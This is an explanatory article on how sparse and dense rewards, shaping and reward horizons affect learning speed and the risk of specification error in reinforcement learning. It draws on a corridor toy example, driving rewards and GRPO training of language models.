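# Detailed or sparse rewards in reinforcement learning: learning speed and the risk of specifying the wrong task

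## What does it mean to put knowledge into a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a formula written by the designer produces a number, the reward. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have trained board-game programs, robots, simulated drivers and language models this way.

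The designer of a self-driving car could reward the agent only for arriving at its destination. But designers know a good deal about driving before training starts: cars belong in lanes, tailgating is dangerous, and sharp steering is usually a bad sign. They can add any of this knowledge to the reward function as extra rewards or penalties. How much they add affects both how fast the agent learns and what it learns to do.

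### States, actions and returns

The standard model divides time into steps. At each step the agent is in some state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish.

The learning algorithm searches for a policy with a high return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Most algorithms count later rewards for less. They use a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward's worth. If r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ for the second and so on, the return is

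G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose a robot is in a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. It starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step, except that moving left from cell 0 leaves it in place. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching cell 10, which ends the episode, and no reward otherwise. The state is the cell number.

A robot that always moves right arrives on its tenth move, nine steps after the first, so its return is γ⁹, or about 0.39 with γ = 0.9. A robot that takes one step back needs twelve moves, so its return is γ¹¹, or about 0.31. If γ were 1, both returns would be 1, and the robot would have no reason to prefer the direct route.

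The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. For the robot that always moves right, the value is 1 in cell 9, 0.9 in cell 8, 0.81 in cell 7, and so on down to 0.39 in cell 0. For a robot that always moves left, every cell has value 0. Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 earns no reward, but it raises the always-right value from 0.53 to 0.59, so these values contain information about progress that the reward lacks. An agent given these values could move to whichever neighbouring cell has the higher value, but without them it has to work them out from the rewards it receives.

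Researchers treat the discount factor, γ, in slightly different ways. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) leaves it out of the definition of a driving task and regards it as an aid to the learning algorithm. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) notes that γ is formally part of the problem, but that people usually pick it to suit the algorithm. In the corridor, the choice of γ changes the task from getting to cell 10 at any time, when γ = 1, to getting there soon, when γ is below 1.

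### The metric, the task's reward and the shaping reward

People use "reward" for things that need separate names. The task metric is the measure of success that the designer cares about, whether or not the agent trains on it. Booth and colleagues define it as a function that scores a whole run, for example 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Knox and colleagues average such scores over the runs that a policy produces, which gives each policy a single number and lets policies be ranked. In the corridor, the metric is whether the robot reaches cell 10.

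The task's own reward function translates that metric into rewards for individual steps. This is easy in the corridor, where the reward of 1 at cell 10 is enough. Booth and colleagues point out that it is not always possible, because some metrics depend on the whole history of a run in ways that no step-by-step reward reproduces. Where an exact translation exists, it is often sparse, and they report that designers commonly replace it with a denser reward because sparse rewards can be hard to learn from.

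A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds to guide learning. If R is the task's own reward and F the extra one, the agent trains on R + F. Definitions of shaping vary in the literature. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a change to the reward that speeds learning without altering the best policy. This holds for some shaping rewards, notably those built from a potential function (a score for each state), but not for extra rewards in general. Here the term covers any reward added to guide learning, whether or not it changes the best policy.

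One driving task shows how far apart these can lie. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, train agents to follow routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The metric is the simulator's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route that the car completes by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. Roach, an earlier agent, trained on a different formula, with payments for being close to a desired speed, a desired position and a desired orientation, all of which hand-written rules computed. Jaeger and colleagues replace that with

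rₜ = RCₜ × (∏ pₜ) − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route covered during the step and the factors pₜ, between 0 and 1, cut the payment while the car is, say, speeding. A major infraction such as a collision ends the episode, so the car can collect nothing more, and T subtracts a further point for collisions and for running red lights. Both formulas pay at nearly every step. The second pays for the thing that the metric counts, and the first pays largely for resembling a competent driver.

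### Outcomes and hints

Knox and colleagues base their account of reward design on the difference between measuring outcomes and rewarding behaviour that tends to lead to good outcomes. They list outcomes that people care about in driving, including progress to the destination, time spent, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. They also collected examples of terms in published driving rewards that target behaviour instead. These include penalties for straying from the centre of the lane, changing lanes, steering anything but straight and having the turn signal on, as well as a bonus for overtaking. Knox and colleagues advise designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them."

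A sceptic could reply that outcome terms cause trouble too. A penalty for using fuel might discourage a car from accelerating out of the way of a crash, much as a penalty for changing lanes might discourage it from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the designer wants both fuel economy and safety, so when the agent trades one for the other at the right rate, the total improves. Nobody wants fewer lane changes for their own sake, so an agent can collect more of that reward while the drive as a whole gets worse. This is a good answer, but it depends heavily on the rate being right. Fuel is measured in litres and safety in crashes, so the designer must choose the weights that make them comparable.

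To tell an outcome from a hint in practice, Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest listing the objectives that come to mind and asking why each one matters. "Avoid traffic" matters because it saves time, so the fundamental objective is to minimise time. Similarly, "avoid tolls" becomes "minimise cost", and "drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". The designer stops asking when the answers no longer lead to a more basic objective.

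The same formula can measure success at one task and serve only as a hint about how to do another. One reward that Knox and colleagues examined favours the right-hand lane when it is free. Some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are passing, so the term measures obedience to the law there, but elsewhere it is a hint about how to drive.

Published rewards tend to mix outcomes and hints. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a reward with four terms: a reward for distance gained along the lane, a reward proportional to speed, a penalty for distance from the lane's centre, and a final reward for completing the route or penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The first and last terms measure outcomes, and the lane-centre penalty is a hint. The speed term is harder to classify. Passengers want to arrive early, but travel time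 measures that directly and the distance term already favours a car that covers ground quickly, so the speed term is probably best called a hint.

A longer formula does not always contain more hints. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes two driving agents with identical networks and different rewards. The simple reward covers reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. The complex one adds terms for lane alignment, lane centring, comfort and several other things. Lane centring is a hint, but comfort is an outcome for anyone in the car. The complex reward also raises the weights on collisions and on leaving the road from 0.5 to 3.0, so the agents differ in how heavily crashes are penalised as well as in how much guidance they get.

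### Sparse or dense, right or wrong

A sparse reward is zero, or constant, except on rare events such as reaching the goal. A dense reward varies at most steps. Discussions of reward design often run this together with the question of whether the reward is correct, as if sparse rewards were honest and dense ones suspect. But density concerns how often the number changes, and correctness concerns whether the behaviour with the highest return is the behaviour the designer wants. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) keeps such things apart when it classifies the reward terms in use, with one column for a term's purpose and another for whether it is dense or sparse. Driving supplies examples of every combination of density and purpose:

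| | Measures an outcome | Hints at a method |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Fuel burned; share of the route covered in each step | Distance from the lane's centre; steering angle |
| Sparse | Arrival; collision | Bonus for overtaking; penalty for changing lanes |

A reward term can be nonzero at almost every step and still be sparse. The CARLA review also lists a small bonus for each step without a collision. The bonus stays the same until the car crashes, so it gives the agent no more information about its ordinary driving than a penalty for crashing would.

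A dense reward can be wrong even when it measures only an outcome and gives no hints about how to achieve it. Knox and colleagues consider the obvious measure of progress for a car, the fraction of the route that it covers in each step. Suppose one car always stops exactly halfway, and another completes half of its trips and declines to set out on the rest. Both average 0.5 per trip, but Knox and colleagues say they would much prefer the second service for their own commutes.

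A sparse reward can be wrong as well. In 2018 Isele and colleagues trained a car to cross intersections with a reward that Knox and colleagues reproduce: +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 at every step. The step penalty is constant, so the reward is still sparse, and none of the three terms gives the car guidance on how to drive. Ignoring the step penalty, a car that never moves scores 0, and so does a car that crashes once for every ten successful crossings. Any car that crashes less often than that scores better than a parked one. The step penalty makes the problem worse, because the parked car keeps incurring it until time runs out. Knox and colleagues do a fuller calculation and find that driving can score better than staying parked even with more crashes per kilometre than they estimate for a drunk teenager. A designer might deliberately keep the collision penalty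 low, because a high one can teach an unskilled agent to stay parked. In that case, although a collision is a real outcome of the task, its penalty is set to help the agent learn and no longer reflects how bad a crash is.

### Three things to tell a robot in a corridor

In the corridor the task's own reward is sparse and correct. A designer who finds it too slow to learn from has at least three pieces of knowledge to add:

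- The distance to the goal. From cell s the robot is 10 − s moves away, and the designer could charge a penalty at each step in proportion to that distance.
- The direction of travel. Cell 10 lies to the right, so each move to the right could earn a small payment.
- A halfway mark. Every route to cell 10 passes through cell 5, so entering cell 5 could earn a bonus.

All of these are hints, since the metric counts only arrival. The first two would make the reward dense, while the halfway bonus would add one more rewarded event but leave the reward sparse. The facts behind the hints are not in dispute, but they don't determine the rewards. The designer still has to decide how large the bonus at cell 5 is, whether the robot receives it once or on every visit, and whether a move to the left is penalized.

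Putting knowledge into the reward function can help an agent do well on the task metric with less experience. It can also change which behaviour earns the highest return without the designer noticing.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a driving example of both effects. Rewarding a car for staying near the centreline can help it quickly learn to keep to the road, but when combined with safety rewards, the same reward may leave it trailing other vehicles at low speed.

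This benefit is called sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level on the task metric. If one robot needs 200 episodes before it reliably reaches cell 10 and another needs 2,000, the first is ten times as sample-efficient. The comparison has to use the task metric because an agent's return includes any shaping rewards, so a high return may only mean that the robot has collected many of them.

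A specification error is a difference between the behaviour that earns the most reward and the behaviour that the designer wants. Specification risk is the chance that a reward contains such an error and nobody notices it, weighted by the harm it would do. The same undetected error is therefore much riskier in a car on a public road than in a simulated corridor.

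## Why is learning from sparse rewards slow?

The robot in the corridor earns nothing until it reaches cell 10. Suppose it learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated return, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every move it adjusts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If every table entry starts at zero and every reward so far has been zero, the term in brackets is also zero, so the table can remain unchanged after a thousand moves. Left and right then have equal values in every cell, and the robot can only choose between them at random.

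The first arrival at cell 10 changes only the entry for moving right from cell 9. The next time the robot moves from cell 8 to cell 9, the entry for that move rises as well. On direct runs, the information travels back one cell per episode, so it takes ten arrivals to reach cell 0. The robot therefore has to wait for a first success and then for its effect to spread back to earlier choices.

### Waiting for the first success

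The wait for the first reward is short in this corridor. A robot that moves at random takes two moves on average to get from cell 0 to cell 1, because half of its moves from cell 0 leave it in place. Getting from cell 1 to cell 2 takes four, because half of its moves from cell 1 take it back to cell 0. Each further cell takes two more moves than the one before, so the robot reaches the end after an average of 2 + 4 + … + 20 = 110 moves. For a corridor of n moves, the average is n(n + 1).

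If every move to the left instead sends the robot back to cell 0, the reward and the distance to the goal stay the same, and the best policy is still to move right ten times. But a robot moving at random now has to move right ten times in a row, which happens on average once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. An attempt lasts about two moves on average, so the robot needs about 2,000 moves to reach the goal. The exact average for a goal n cells away is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 moves, or 2,046 when n is 10.

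| Moves to the goal | Average wait, ordinary corridor | Average wait, corridor with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 62 |
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 |
| 20 | 420 | 2,097,150 |

At one move per second, a robot in the 20-cell corridor would wait seven minutes for the reward under the first rule and 24 days under the second. The reward is therefore hard to learn from because success becomes rare, not because of distance alone. Under the second rule, each extra cell halves the chance of success.

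The second wait is no longer than the first in this example. After one success the robot has learned which move to make in cell 9, so it only has to reach cell 9 by luck, which is twice as likely as reaching cell 10. After the next success it only has to reach cell 8. If the robot follows its table and breaks ties at random, the first success takes about half of all the attempts it will need.

Researchers often use chains like this to study exploration. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes one in which only one action at each step leads onward, and finds that an agent exploring at random needs a number of episodes exponential in the chain's length. The same paper finds a similar pattern of early returns in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game known for being hard to explore. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora,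 2003) adds that the search for the goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if the agent's starting value estimates are too low. With optimistic estimates and a deterministic environment, the time is only polynomial, because the agent lowers its estimate for each action that returns less than expected and moves on to one it has not tried.

### When all sixteen attempts fail

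The same problem occurs when language models train on questions with checkable answers. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to one question, and a program scores each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average, then makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely. If the answers are all wrong or all correct, every score equals the average and the model does not change.

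With 16 attempts and a success rate of p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶:

| Success rate | Chance of at least one success in 16 | Information per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81.5% | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 14.9% | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.01 bits |

The last column applies a formula from *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which treats each pass or fail as a coin toss. The result carries the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time, and almost none when success or failure is nearly certain. At a success rate of 0.1%, the model learns nothing from about 63 out of 64 groups.

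A model learns something from a group of attempts with one success, but less than from a group split evenly between successes and failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the size of the update depends on the standard deviation of the group's scores. For k successes among 16 attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(16 − k))/16, which is 0.24 for one success and 0.5 for eight.

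Problems with several steps can easily have success rates this low. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) considers a five-step problem in which the model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%, and a group of 16 attempts contains a success less than 4% of the time. Doubling the success rate on each step would raise the overall rate 32-fold, to nearly 8%. But a reward for the final answer doesn't reward improvement on one step while the model still fails at another.

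*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups were uninformative at the worst point of its training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at many points in training and finds that performance tends to be worse when a larger share of problems has no correct attempt (a correlation of −0.86). The correlation is weak evidence about causes, since a worse model will fail every attempt on more problems. A reward that stays at zero may also have nothing to do with difficulty. For such cases, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, advises checking the code that extracts the model's answers as well as the variance within groups.

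Discarding the uninformative groups saves computation but doesn't help with the hardest questions. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open-source training system that drops every question the model gets right in all or none of its attempts, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. The system reaches the same performance sooner this way. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues, however, that with a fixed group size, most hard questions will be discarded, so the model trains on questions of middling difficulty. The alternative is to make more attempts at the hard questions, but at a success rate of 0.1%, the model needs 693 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

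Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested what happens when a model never succeeds. They gave a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and asked it for the path from the centre to a given tip. On stars with ten arms of ten nodes, its success rate stayed at zero with all four training methods they tried: plain outcome rewards, two methods that score intermediate steps, and one that encourages varied answers. The model learned the task with all four methods on stars with three arms of three nodes, where it started at about 20%.

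The two step-scoring methods failed even though both are meant to supply a dense reward. They score a step by running many continuations from before and after it and comparing how often these succeed. When no continuation succeeds, every step scores zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then let a stronger model write the continuations for one of the methods, which produced nonzero scores for at least half of the steps. Even with this denser reward, the trained model failed and often lapsed into repeating characters, perhaps because the stronger model's behaviour was too different from its own.

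Adding easier graphs, with five arms of five nodes, to the training data did enable the model to learn the hard graphs, with no change to the reward or the algorithm. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) offers a theory that fits this result. In its simplified reasoning task, a smooth range of difficulty lets progress on easy problems carry over to slightly harder ones, while large gaps in difficulty produce long plateaus and sudden jumps in performance.

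### Few actions pay, or pay comes late

The corridor with resets is sparse in two ways. Only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten moves earns a reward, and the reward comes only at the end. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) call a reward spatially sparse if few actions earn much, and temporally sparse if it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. "Spatial" refers to the space of possible actions, so a mathematics question with one right answer among millions is also spatially sparse.

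To separate the two effects, Vastola and Rajan built a model simple enough to solve with equations. An agent has to catch a target that may be moving in D dimensions. At the start of an episode it observes some features of the situation, such as the target's velocity. It then commits to a sequence of M velocities, u₀ to u_{M−1}, each lasting a time Δt, which carry it to an endpoint x. If the target finishes at f, the return is

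G = −(c/2) Σ ‖uₜ‖² Δt + g(κ/2π)^(D/2) exp(−κ‖x − f‖²/2)

The first term is a small penalty for effort. The second is a bell-shaped reward of overall size g, which is high only if the agent ends within about 1/√κ of the target. Raising κ narrows this region and makes the reward spatially sparser. The reward is also temporally sparse because the second term depends on the agent's final position, which all the velocities together determine.

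The agent learns by REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes the actions in an episode more likely in proportion to the return that followed. In the simplest version there are no features and the target always finishes in the same place. Let E be the squared distance between the agent's average endpoint and the target, measured in units of the effective target width, which combines the target's size with the amount of random variation in the agent's movements. If effort costs are negligible, E changes during training at the rate

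dE/dτ = −C × E × exp(−E/2)

where τ is training time and C is a constant that depends on the learning rate, among other things. Near the target the exponential factor is close to 1, and the error shrinks by a steady proportion. Five widths away, E is 25 and the factor is about four millionths. The agent almost never lands close enough to be paid, so it has almost nothing to learn from.

The time needed to reach the target therefore grows roughly as exp(E₀/2)/E₀, where E₀ is the initial error. So an agent that starts five widths away takes more than 50 times as long as one that starts four widths away, and one that starts six widths away takes about 170 times as long as one that starts at five. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, D, if the agent's starting aim and the target's position vary independently in each dimension, because the typical squared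 distance between them then grows in proportion to D.

The number of time steps, M, makes no such difference. In Vastola and Rajan's simulations, which used 500 random seeds in one and two dimensions, the learning time stayed about the same as M increased. Delaying the reward did add a second phase of learning. The agent first learned to reach the target by a crooked path, then gradually straightened the path because of a small penalty for effort. This second phase can take a while, but its error shrinks at a steady proportional rate regardless of M.

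Some of this insensitivity comes from how the model is set up. Its learning rate is multiplied by M, without which the endpoint would move M times more slowly. Its starting parameters are also chosen so that the spread of endpoints does not depend on M. Both choices are reasonable, and a slowdown proportional to M would still be mild compared with an exponential one. But they mean that adding steps never makes the target harder to hit. In the corridor with resets, every extra step halves the chance of success, so a longer task is also a spatially sparser one. Many real tasks are probably like this, and for them the finding that temporal sparsity is fairly harmless gives little reason to expect fast learning.

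Vastola and Rajan also find two conditions under which the slowdown grows polynomially with the agent's initial distance from the target. One is an exploration schedule that varies the agent's movements widely when it is far from the target and less as it gets closer. With the best schedule, learning time grows with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance multiplies the time by about eight. The time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it is orders of magnitude shorter than without the schedule. To use the best schedule, the designer would have to know roughly where the target is, because the schedule varies movements most along the line from the agent's current aim to the target.

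The other condition, which requires no such knowledge, is that the features vary a lot from one episode to the next. The agent's weights on those features then move away from their correct values at first. This scatters its endpoints more widely, so it hits the target more often and learns from the hits. The cubic law holds again if the features vary so much that the weights adjust far faster than the agent's average aim. A task with more to learn can therefore be easier to learn, much as the hard graphs became learnable once Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in easier ones.

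Several assumptions limit these results, and Vastola and Rajan say plainly that they do not claim to explain every environment:

- The policy is linear in the features and has separate parameters for each time step, whereas a neural network normally shares parameters across steps.
- The task is open-loop. The agent chooses all its velocities without seeing what the earlier ones did, and nothing it does affects the target. A robot or a car has to react as it goes.
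- The equations follow the average update over an unlimited number of episodes, each with a tiny effect, so chance plays no part in learning.

The averaging in the model probably makes sparse rewards look easier to learn from than they are. The chance of a hit in the model is never quite zero, so the average update always includes a small step towards the target. A real agent trains on a limited number of episodes, and if none of them succeeds, its updates include no such step.

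### Does late payment ever cost more?

Other theoretical work partly supports the idea that delay alone is harmless. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) shows how to turn a fixed set of recorded episodes, each with only a total reward, into data with a reward for each step. If the recordings cover the relevant situations well enough, the loss in statistical efficiency is at most polynomial in episode length.

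Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that gather their own data. Under similar conditions on coverage, their algorithm learns from end-of-episode rewards almost as efficiently as earlier ones learn from per-step rewards. But they also construct a two-step problem where the number of episodes needed grows with the square of d, the number of parameters in the reward function, if the agent sees a reward after each step, and exponentially in d if it sees only the total. They prove the exponential growth by showing that learning from the total is as hard as a problem in which the payoff can be zero for all but a narrow range of actions. Seeing only the total can apparently turn a reward that is informative almost everywhere into one that is spatially sparse.

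The benefit of more frequent feedback also depends on the form of that feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) divide each episode into m equal segments and give the agent feedback only at the end of each. If the feedback is the sum of the rewards in the segment, having more segments hardly helps. If it is a thumbs up or down, the reward lost during learning includes a factor of exp(Hr/2m), where H is the number of steps in the episode and r is the largest possible reward per step. For 20 steps and a maximum reward of 1, that factor is about 22,000 with one segment and about 12 with four. Over a long segment, the rewards can add up to so much that the feedback is nearly always the same, and the agent can't tell a good action from a bad one. A group of sixteen failed answers is similarly uninformative because they all receive the same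 feedback.

### The cost of searching everywhere

An agent can do much better than wander at random. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) analyses a chain of length N on which exploring through occasional random actions takes on the order of 2ᴺ episodes, while deliberately heading for uncertain states takes on the order of N. In the corridor with resets, a robot that remembered which moves had failed and always returned to the furthest cell it had reached would make at most one mistake per cell and arrive within 65 moves. The random robot needs 2,046 on average.

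This works well because the corridor has only eleven states. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) points out that even the best general-purpose exploration methods must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once, because the reward could be anywhere. Suppose a robot arm has seven joints, and each can be in ten positions and move at ten speeds. The arm then has 10¹⁴ states, and a simulator that visited a million new ones every second would need about three years to visit them all.

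Gupta and colleagues think this explains why much practical work doesn't use the many exploration methods that have good theoretical guarantees, such as bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states. Practitioners more often put what they know about the task into the reward, so that the agent doesn't have to search where the designer already knows there is nothing to find.

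## How much faster does a shaped reward make learning?

Gupta and colleagues go on to work out how much of this search a designer's knowledge can save. They represent the knowledge as a rough value function, written Ṽ, which is the designer's guess at how much return a perfect agent could collect from each state. The true amount is V*. The guess has to satisfy

V*(s) ≤ β × Ṽ(s)

in every state s, where β is a number no smaller than 1. If the guess never exceeds the true value, β measures how good it is. With β = 1 the designer already knows the value function, and with β = 3 the true value of a state may be up to three times the guess.

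### Ruling out half of a maze

Their algorithm builds on UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), a standard method for efficient exploration. A UCBVI agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state, uses those counts to estimate where the actions lead, and plans with the estimates. It also adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N after N tries. The bonus has to keep the agent's value estimates above the true values, because otherwise a few unlucky outcomes could make it abandon a good action. If an episode has H steps and each step gives a reward between 0 and 1, an agent with no other information has to allow for a return as high as H.

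Gupta and colleagues use the guess to scale the bonus, so that the agent spends fewer tries on actions that lead to unpromising states. They also cap the agent's value estimate for each state at β × Ṽ(s).

For example, suppose the robot starts in cell 0 of a longer corridor, with cells numbered from −10 to 10. The reward is still in cell 10 and γ is 0.9. (Gupta and colleagues use undiscounted episodes of fixed length, but the reasoning is the same.) The true value of cell 0 is 0.39 and that of cell −1 is 0.35. If the designer's guess is accurate and β is 1.2, the cap on cell −1 is 0.42. Moving left delays the reward by a step, so it can be worth at most 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.38. The robot's estimate for moving right stays at 0.39 or above, so it stops going left once it has tried that move often enough to know where it leads, without having to visit most of the cells on that side. With β = 1.5,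 moving left could be worth up to 0.47, and the robot has to explore further left before it can rule out that side.

Gupta and colleagues illustrate the same effect with a maze where the agent starts in the middle and the goal lies on one side. Without a hint, the agent has to explore nearly the whole maze, but a good hint lets it ignore half of the cells. Gupta and colleagues call the remaining states the effective state space, which excludes every state that the agent can reach only through an action whose cap is at least some margin, Δ, below the best available value. The agent needs at most about (βṼₘₐₓ/Δ)² tries to reject such an action, where Ṽₘₐₓ is the largest guess for any state. Halving Δ quadruples this limit. But an agent that rejects the only doorway to a thousand useless cells doesn't have to explore any of them.

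They measure learning by regret, which is the total return that the agent loses over T episodes by not following the best policy from the start. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound has the form

Regret(T) ≤ H × β × Ṽₘₐₓ × √(S × A × T) + C

where S is the size of the effective state space, A is the number of actions, and C is the cost of ruling out the other states. C grows only with the logarithm of T, so the first term dominates in long runs. Dividing that term by T gives an average loss per episode proportional to √(S/T). Halving the number of states therefore halves the number of episodes that the agent needs to bring this loss down to a given level. The bound is a worst-case guarantee, however, and doesn't predict the speed-up in any particular maze.

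In their simulations, Gupta and colleagues made the hint by multiplying each state's true value by a random factor, within ranges set by β = 1.5 and β = 1.9. They compared plain UCBVI with versions that added capping, bonus scaling, or both, in an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor in which the agent starts in the middle. The version with both changes had the least regret throughout. Capping alone usually came second, so ruling states out seems to account for most of the benefit.

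The gain was much larger in the double corridor, which has many irrelevant cells, than in the single one, where all exploration leads the same way. Results were similar for β = 1.2 and β = 1.5, but a very large β slowed learning, especially in corridors with few routes to the goal. When the algorithm had to choose β from the returns it received, it did about as well as when it was given β, though less so as β grew. All of these hints were made by distorting the right answer, which a designer facing a new task would not have.

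This method keeps the original task because the hint directs the agent's search, but the agent gets no reward for following it. The exploration bonus fades with experience, and a valid cap can't exclude the best policy because it is never below the true value. But if the designer sets β too low, a cap may fall below the true value of a good state, and the agent may discard the best route. The bound does not cover the more common practice of adding hand-made terms to the reward itself.

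### How far ahead does the agent have to look?

*The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) centres on the reward horizon, the number of decisions an agent has to look ahead before it can tell from the rewards which action is best now. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state that the best policy visits, the best plan for the next H steps starts with the right action. The definition allows a small chance of error and requires the difference between good and bad plans to be reasonably large compared with the random variation in their returns.

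In the original corridor, the robot in cell 0 has to plan ten moves ahead to find any reward, so the reward horizon is 10. A one-off bonus for entering cell 5 reduces the horizon to 5, and a reward for every move to the right reduces it to 1. A learner that tries every plan as long as the reward horizon once in each of the ten cells before the goal needs 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 tries with a horizon of 10, 320 with a horizon of 5, and 20 with a horizon of 1.

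Laud and DeJong prove a general version of this for an algorithm called Horizon-Learn, which solves these short planning problems one state at a time. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with the reward horizon, but only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that a good policy visits, and it doesn't depend on the total number of states. So a hint that shortens the horizon can greatly reduce the experience needed, even in a very large environment.

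Delay slows Horizon-Learn considerably because it also makes the reward spatially sparser. Horizon-Learn tests each sequence of actions separately, so every extra step multiplies the number of sequences. This is consistent with Vastola and Rajan's finding that late rewards are fairly harmless, because in their model one update can improve all of the movements together.

A reward horizon of 1 means that the agent can act well by looking only at the next reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) gives a related condition for tasks that require memory. It calls a reward "potentially dense" if no shaping reward built from a potential function could improve a policy that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Under some further conditions, an agent with such a reward needs no lookahead. So an agent may still need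 to plan ahead even if the reward is nonzero at every step, because the immediate rewards may rank the actions wrongly.

Laud and DeJong tested the effect of the horizon with ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged walker, which had to walk as far as possible in a fixed time of about 30 actions. They took the best shaping function from their earlier work and varied only when the agent received it, either after every action or as an average after every 5 or 15 actions. They recorded the first episode in which the average distance walked over ten runs reached 11 metres.

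| Shaping reward | Episodes to reach 11 m | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| After every action | 1,400 | 5.0 times |
| After every 5 actions | 2,700 | 2.6 times |
| After every 15 actions | 4,500 | 1.6 times |
| None | 7,000 | – |

All the shaped versions used the same shaping function, so the drop from 4,500 episodes to 1,400 came from more frequent feedback. But Laud and DeJong chose a function they already knew worked well, so the fivefold speed-up is closer to what a good shaping function can achieve than to what a designer should expect from a first attempt.

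### Hints in a grid

Simple grids allow a more precise test because the experimenter can calculate the best route. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) used a grid in which the agent starts in one corner and receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the opposite corner. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Klassen (2016) explains their shaping reward in a lecture on the paper. An agent heading for the goal advances by about 0.8 cells per step, so the value of a state is roughly −d/0.8, where d is its distance from the goal in cells. Ng and colleagues used this estimate as a potential function and added the change in potential to the reward after every move. A step towards the goal then gives a total reward of 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, and a step away gives −1.25 − 1 = −2.25. They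 also tested the same potential at half strength.

A harder version required the agent to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Here the potential depended on the number of flags collected, n:

Φ = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is a rough estimate of the number of steps that the agent would need to reach the goal directly. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. This rewards progress through the list without telling the agent where the flags are. Ng and colleagues also tested a more finely tuned estimate, and report that potentials of these kinds can cut learning time substantially.

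Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, varied the reward horizon from 1 to 198 on a similar grid of 100 by 100 cells, where the shortest route takes 198 moves. He divided the grid into bands by distance from the start and chose potentials that gave the agent accurate feedback only when it crossed from one band to the next, so wider bands meant a longer horizon.

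Laud ran Q-learning 100 times for each setting and counted the moves it took to learn a route of under 300 steps. A route that short is close to the best possible, since 198 moves at 80% average progress take about 250 steps. Between horizons of 1 and 10, every increase slowed learning. With a horizon of 198, the agent learned hardly any faster than with no shaping. Above about 100, some longer horizons gave faster learning than shorter ones. Laud attributes this to the shape of the grid, which made the wider bands give much larger rewards at their far edge.

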